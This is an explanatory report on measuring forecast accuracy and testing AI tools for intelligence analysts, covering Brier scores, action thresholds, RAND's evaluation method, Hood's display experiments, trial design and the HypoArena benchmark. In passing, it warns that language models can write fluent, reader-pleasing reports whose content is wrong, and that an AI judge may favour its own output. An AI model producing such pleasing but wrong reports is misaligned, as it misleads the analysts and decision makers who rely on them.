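The score measures discrimination as well as calibration. Discrimination is the ability to separate the countries that have coups from those that do not. Suppose 20 of 100 countries have coups. One analyst gives every country a 20 percent chance and scores 0.16. Another gives 20 countries an 80 percent chance, and 16 of them have coups, then gives the other 80 a 5 percent chance, and four of them do. Both analysts are perfectly calibrated, but the first shows no discrimination, so the second gets a better score of 0.07.

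A raw score is hard to interpret without a simple rule to compare it with. For example, *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* reports that lead researchers put the chance that their trials would close on time at 72 percent on average, but only 13 percent of the trials did. Their Brier score was 0.52, far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50 percent. A rule based on how often trials usually close on time scored 0.14.

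For rare events, even a bad forecaster can get a good-looking score. If 1 percent of ships carry missile parts, someone who gives every ship a zero chance will score 0.01. A tool that scores 0.02 on these ships is worse than no tool, while an analyst who scores 0.18 on hard political questions may be doing well.

### Scores for real intelligence forecasts

Canadian researchers have shown that an agency can score its everyday work. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, assessed 1,514 forecasts from intelligence reports and found both calibration and discrimination very good. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones. The forecasts came from two teams in Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which informs government leaders about the Middle East and Africa (Yirka, 2014, *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*).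 Barnes had worked there, and Mandel worked for the Canadian defence department's research agency, so they had access that most outsiders lack.

The study was possible because the forecasts included numerical probabilities. Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, published two examples with the sensitive details removed. In one, the analysts considered it "very unlikely", or 1 in 10, that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. In the other, they were "almost certain", or 9 in 10, that distrust would keep a country and an armed group from forming a stronger alliance. US analysts who follow Directive 203 use "almost certain" for 95 to 99 percent, so anyone scoring both Canadian and US forecasts would need the numbers as well as the words.

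The Canadian analysts' scores may partly reflect easy questions. *A quantitative assessment of the quality of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel, Barnes and Richards, 2013), an earlier report on the same project, used 1,422 forecasts with known outcomes. Such a study leaves out forecasts whose outcomes stay secret, and those may be harder. Some of the forecasts were also probably easy, because many countries do not go to war in any given six months. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, praised the research but worried about "apple-orange comparisons" with earlier studies in which experts did worse. If the experts in those studies faced harder questions, the difference in scores does not show that Canadian analysts are better forecasters.

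A forecasting tournament avoids this problem by giving everyone the same questions. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* reports on one in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years. Some people were consistently better than others, and people tended to do better if they were trained in probability or worked in a team that shared information. Anyone testing an AI tool therefore has to spread the better forecasters across the groups being compared. The number of forecasts can also be misleading, because 199 events provide only 199 outcomes however many forecasts people make, and one unexpected war could affect dozens of them.

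IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which Ish and colleagues describe, combined human and machine forecasts in the hope that machines would offset people's biases and people would recognise unusual situations. To test whether such a combination helps, researchers have to give the same questions to the people, the machine and the two together on the same day. If a machine scores 0.12 on one set of questions and analysts score 0.15 on another, researchers can't tell which is better. The questions must also be about future events, because a model that can search the web may otherwise find the answers.

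Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, argue that agencies can add forecasting to their existing methods without replacing them. For example, every major report could include two or three short-term questions with clear answers. After a year, an agency would have a record it could use to judge the next tool.

### When a probability is high enough to act on

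A more accurate forecast is worth having only if it can lead to a better decision. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a miss and P the probability of the threat. Acting costs (1 − P)F on average, because it is a mistake only when there is no threat. Doing nothing costs P × M. Acting is therefore better when

P > F/(F + M)

If failing to stop a ship with missile parts would be 19 times as bad as boarding an innocent one, the threshold for boarding is 1/20, or 5 percent. The ship in the earlier example has an 8 percent probability of carrying missile parts, so it is worth inspecting. But if the proposal is to sink the ship, and sinking an innocent ship would be nine times as bad as letting a guilty one through, the threshold is 90 percent, and the same report is far from enough to justify an attack.

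The formula holds only if acting always stops the threat. If inspectors would miss hidden parts half the time, boarding the ship would prevent only half the expected harm. The threshold would then rise from 5 to 9.5 percent, so an inspection at 8 percent would no longer be worthwhile.

Two equally accurate tools can also differ greatly in value. Here, each tool checks 1,000 ships, of which 50 carry missile parts. The less serious kind of error costs 1 unit and the more serious kind costs 20:

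| | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Total cost if misses are worse | Total cost if false alarms are worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool A | 40 | 10 | 95% | 810 | 240 |
| Tool B | 10 | 40 | 95% | 240 | 810 |

An agency should prefer Tool B for choosing ships to inspect and Tool A for choosing targets for a strike. An accuracy figure alone would not help it choose between them.

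A better Brier score also does not always lead to better decisions. Suppose the government inspects a ship when the estimate is above 5 percent. A tool that correctly raises an estimate from 60 to 90 percent improves the score but does not change the decision, because the government would have inspected the ship anyway. Correctly lowering an estimate from 7 to 3 percent hardly affects the score but prevents the inspection of an innocent ship. Tests should therefore include many cases near the threshold.

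Putting a value on F and M is the difficult part. Ish and colleagues point out that an advertiser can measure both kinds of error in dollars, whereas a missed missile attack kills people and a false alarm disrupts a base's normal work. The formula uses only the ratio of F to M, but someone still has to choose that ratio, and it should be the decision maker rather than the analyst or the software company. A rough range is often enough. If a miss is between five and 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold lies between 2 and 17 percent. A probability of 30 percent then justifies acting, but at 8 percent the decision depends on the exact ratio.

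### RAND's method of judging a tool by the next step

Ideally, an agency would measure how much a tool improves national security. Ish and colleagues consider this impractical, because one would have to trace the tool's output through the analyst's report and the government's decision to its effect on the world, then work out what would have happened otherwise. They instead ask how well the tool supports the next step in the process. This leads them to divide tools by function:

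| Function | Example | What to measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prioritising information | Recommends reports to an analyst | Useful items found in the time available |
| Supporting collection | Uses intercepts to decide where to point a satellite | Useful images for the satellite time used |
| Automated analysis | Translates and summarises intercepts | Quality by the standards that apply to human work |
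| Supporting evaluation | Sorts reports by the intelligence priority they serve | Performance compared with the people who now do the job |

In the researchers' example of the first function, an analyst receives 10,000 images a day, of which ten are useful, and has time to look at 100. Without help, the analyst finds one useful image every ten days. System 1 flags 62 percent of the useful images and 2 percent of the others, which makes it about 98 percent accurate. System 2 flags 10 percent of the useful images and 1 percent of the others, which makes it about 99 percent accurate.

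System 1 flags about six useful images and 200 useless ones. An analyst who looks at 100 of these a day will find about three useful images. System 2 flags one useful image and 100 useless ones, so the same analyst will find only one. The analyst's time limits how many images they can look at, so the less accurate system is three times as helpful. The analyst could also use the tool to save time. To match the old rate of one useful image every ten days, they would need to look at 3.3 images a day with System 1 and ten with System 2.

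The best system depends on how much time the analyst has. For example, a third, very cautious system might flag one useful image and five useless ones. An analyst who can look at only six images a day would find one useful image with this system but only about 0.2 with System 1. An analyst with time for 100 images would find nearly three times as many useful images with System 1 as with the cautious system. Ish and colleagues found that the best setting usually flags exactly as many items as the analyst can review. An agency that cuts its staff should therefore adjust the cut-off and test the system again.

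An error rate alone is not enough to compare a tool with the people who now do the job. A person and a program may both misidentify 5 percent of vehicles, but the person may struggle with dark images and the program with crowded ones. If the important vehicles move at night, the program will probably identify more of them correctly. The number of items checked also matters. If reviewers check 100 of 10,000 reports for objectivity and wrongly criticise 5 percent of them, five analysts have cause to complain. A program with the same error rate that checks every report could produce up to 500 complaints.

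A poor measure can also reward the wrong thing. Ish and colleagues discuss a 2016 ODNI paper that assessed intelligence programmes partly by how often analysts cited the programmes' reports and how valuable readers found them. These measures capture satisfaction more than benefit to the country. They would be especially misleading for language models, which might write fluent reports that please readers even when the content is wrong.

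RAND published the method in 2021, before chatbots became common, but it suits them well because one chatbot can perform all four functions. An agency can separately score the chatbot's search results, translations and suggestions for new collection. The method's main weakness is that it measures a tool's effect only on the next step. A tool might triple the number of useful images an analyst finds without improving any report if the analyst has no time to interpret them.

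### Hood's case for testing person and machine together

Stephen Hood, of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), argues that agencies should test how well people perform with a tool as well as how well the tool performs alone. According to National Academies (2023), a US commission on AI similarly concluded in 2021 that justified confidence in AI depends on how systems perform when they interact with people, and that traditional testing measured this poorly.

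The experiments in Hood (2023), *The Devil You Don't Know*, show that the way an AI's output is displayed can affect analysts' errors, which a test of the AI alone would miss. Hood recruited 75 imagery analysts, of whom 47 finished, to count four-door cars in four blurred satellite images. All of them received a count that supposedly came from an AI. One group saw a single number, while the other saw estimates from six models, with statistics that showed which model fitted best. Analysts in the second group made fewer errors, with an average of 3.9 compared with 6.1. The advice in both groups was random but correct on average, so the difference came from the display.

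The result suggests an agency should test the screen its analysts will use. It does not show that AI helped either group, because nobody counted the cars without advice. The more detailed display may also have worked by making people look harder at the images. The groups did not differ significantly in their reliance on the AI, measured by how far their answers were from its answers. People's own reports of their reliance did not match this measure, so a questionnaire is a poor substitute for it.

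In another experiment, 124 current and former NGA business analysts and editors counted the errors in short texts. Half could choose between the simple and the detailed display. Of those with a choice, 89 percent finished the task, compared with 45 percent of the rest. Hood plausibly takes this as a sign that choice makes people more engaged. But the uneven dropout also makes the groups' accuracy hard to compare, because the people who finished without a choice may have been unusually patient or skilled. A trial should count everyone who started, or at least find out how those who left differed from those who finished.

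### Designing a sound trial

To find out whether an AI tool helps, an agency needs to compare the results of analysts working alone, the machine working alone, and the two together. Comparing the combined results with the analysts' shows whether the tool improves on existing practice, and comparing them with the machine's shows whether the analysts add anything. The analysts working alone should keep their normal search tools, because those are usually the realistic alternative to a chatbot.

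The cases should resemble real work but have known answers that neither the analysts nor the model has seen. Each analyst can do a randomly chosen half of the cases with the tool and the other half without it. This prevents a few brilliant analysts from making one method look better. The order should also vary, because people may carry a habit or a bias from the tool into the cases they do alone. Before the trial starts, the researchers should write down the main comparison. If they instead test ten types of question separately and the tool has no effect on any of them, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will show a "significant" difference.

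Researchers should plant some errors in the machine's answers, such as a dropped caveat or a citation to the wrong passage, and give analysts the documents they need to catch them. Without planted errors, a good model might make too few mistakes for anyone to measure how often analysts notice. But the planted errors change the results, so researchers have to adjust for them. Suppose 30 percent of the machine's answers in the trial are wrong, and analysts keep 95 percent of the right answers and correct 40 percent of the wrong ones. By the earlier formula for team accuracy, they score 78.5 percent, compared with 70 percent for the machine alone. If the machine is right 95 percent of the time in ordinary use, the same behaviour gives about 92 percent, so the analysts would make its answers slightly worse. Even the adjusted figure may be too favourable, because people who see many errors become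 suspicious and may check more than they normally would. One group should therefore see errors at the usual rate.

Time pressure also has to be realistic. An analyst who could open every citation in a free afternoon probably won't with only 20 minutes. Researchers can give everyone the same deadline and compare accuracy, or let people work until they reach a set standard and compare the time they took. Testing the same cases with a short and a long deadline would show whether the tool's benefit depends on having time to check its output.

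Such trials need to be large. To tell 80 percent accuracy from 85 percent, the number of judgments in each group should be about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.85 × 0.15) / (0.85 − 0.8)² ≈ 900

The 1.96 sets the chance of reporting a difference that does not exist at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. Distinguishing 80 percent from 90 percent takes only about 200 judgments per group, because the gap is twice as large.

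The formula assumes that the judgments are independent. If 45 analysts make 20 judgments each, one careless analyst can spoil 20 of the 900. The usual correction multiplies the required number by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of judgments per person and r measures how alike one person's results are. With 20 judgments each and r at 0.05, each group would need about 1,760 judgments, or 88 analysts. Having each analyst work both with and without the tool reduces this number, because differences in skill largely cancel out. The trial also needs many different cases, because 900 judgments about the same ten ships would show only how well the tool works on those ten.

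Few agencies can spare 88 analysts for long. They could instead spread the trial over a year of ordinary work, randomly assigning each routine question to an analyst with the tool or one without it. They would still need planted or simulated cases for rare threats, where one real error could be disastrous.

### Outcomes, graded reasoning and invented cases

There are three main ways to score the results, and each has a different weakness:

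| Method | What it measures | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome scores | Whether probabilities matched real events | Slow, and leaves out questions whose answers stay secret |
| Graded reasoning | Whether the report used its evidence well | A well-argued report can be wrong |
| Invented cases | Hits, misses and false alarms against a known answer | The case may be simpler than reality |

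Reviewers can use the Directive 203 standards to grade a report's reasoning as soon as the report is finished, but they often disagree. *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, an editorial, describes research by Marcoci and colleagues in which single raters applied these standards unreliably and it took groups of three or more to grade reports reliably. Averaging the grades of several raters makes them more reliable. If one rater's grades have a reliability of r, where 1 means perfect consistency, a standard formula puts the reliability of the average of k raters at kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). Three raters with a reliability of 0.4 each would reach 0.67 together.

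Consistent grades can still measure the wrong thing. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, argue that agencies adopted their standards because respected insiders endorsed them, without testing them systematically, and that some current practices may make analysis worse. A language model can easily learn to write reports that have all the required parts. An agency can check whether reports with higher grades are more accurate by comparing grades with outcomes on settled questions. If reports with high grades were no more accurate than those with low grades, the grades can't substitute for outcomes on questions that remain secret.

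More specific checks leave less room for disagreement. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) works out what two of the standards would require of an AI tool. When the tool summarises a surveillance report, for example, it should state that a suspected spy ran red lights and drove the wrong way down a one-way street, not just that the suspect drove "evasively". It should cite the passage and mark any inference. If a later report shows that someone else was driving, the tool should revise its conclusion. A tester could add such a report to the file and see whether the conclusion changes. McMahon presents no results from such tests, but they would be easy to repeat with every new model.

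Invented cases let researchers count errors directly. In *Analysis of noise and bias errors in intelligence information systems*, analysts rated intelligence reports from a fictional scenario for which the researchers had already worked out the correct ratings. A high rating for an important report counted as a hit, and a low rating counted as a miss. The researchers also measured what share of the reports each analyst rated. Both measures are needed because someone who rates only ten of 100 reports can be right about all ten and still leave the vital one unread.

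The writers of an invented case decide its answer, and they might include only the tricks they can think of. A separate team could play the opponent and plant false reports without telling the people running the trial how it did so. Closed real cases are another option if the model has not learned their outcomes.

### Tests of open-ended work

Analysts often have to think of possible explanations before anyone can score how they choose between them. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, July 2026) introduced HypoArena, which tests how well AI models do this. Its 988 cases cover six fields and come from finished documents, such as accident investigations, company filings and research papers, with the conclusions removed. A model receives the remaining facts and has to propose explanations worth investigating, with reasons or checks for each.

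A second AI model compares two sets of hypotheses at a time on qualities such as factual basis, insight and, where a case allows several hypotheses, variety. It makes each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time to cancel out any bias toward the set shown first. Experts judged 1,500 of the same comparisons, and their overall ranking of models was almost identical to the AI's, although agreement was much weaker in biomedical science.

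Comparing answers in pairs also distinguished the models better than grading each answer on its own. In the scientific fields, at least 95 percent of the grades were 4 or higher on a scale from 1 to 5. An agency that grades analysts' reports could also find that nearly all the grades are high, and might learn more by asking reviewers which of two reports is better.

Hypotheses from Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ranked above those taken from the original documents, while hypotheses from the other 12 models ranked below them. GPT-5.4 extracted the hypotheses from the documents, so they don't purely reflect human ability. Stronger successors to these models have also since been released.

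The result most relevant to intelligence agencies comes from a second version of the test, in which models could use 12 techniques from intelligence analysis, including ACH. The effect on scores ranged from a gain of 88 points for Kimi K2.5 to a loss of nearly 60 for Claude Opus 4.6. For comparison, about 365 points separated the best model from the worst. One problem was that the techniques could lead a model to discard good candidates. An agency that builds ACH into its software should therefore test it with the model it uses, and again after an upgrade.

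HypoArena covers generating hypotheses, a stage that the trials of ACH left out because they gave people the hypotheses. But it scores how good the hypotheses look, not whether they are true. It also doesn't include an opponent who plants evidence, or an analyst who has to decide what to do with the model's list of hypotheses. An agency could adapt it by removing the conclusions from its own closed cases and counting how often the model's list includes the explanation that turned out to be right.

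An AI judge may also favour its own output. HypoArena's main judge was not one of the competing models, so it wasn't grading its own output, but it might still favour writing that resembles its own. Human graders would avoid this problem. An agency could take 30 finished assignments, have a model redo each one alone and an analyst redo each one with the model's help, and ask experienced reviewers to grade all three versions without knowing which is which.
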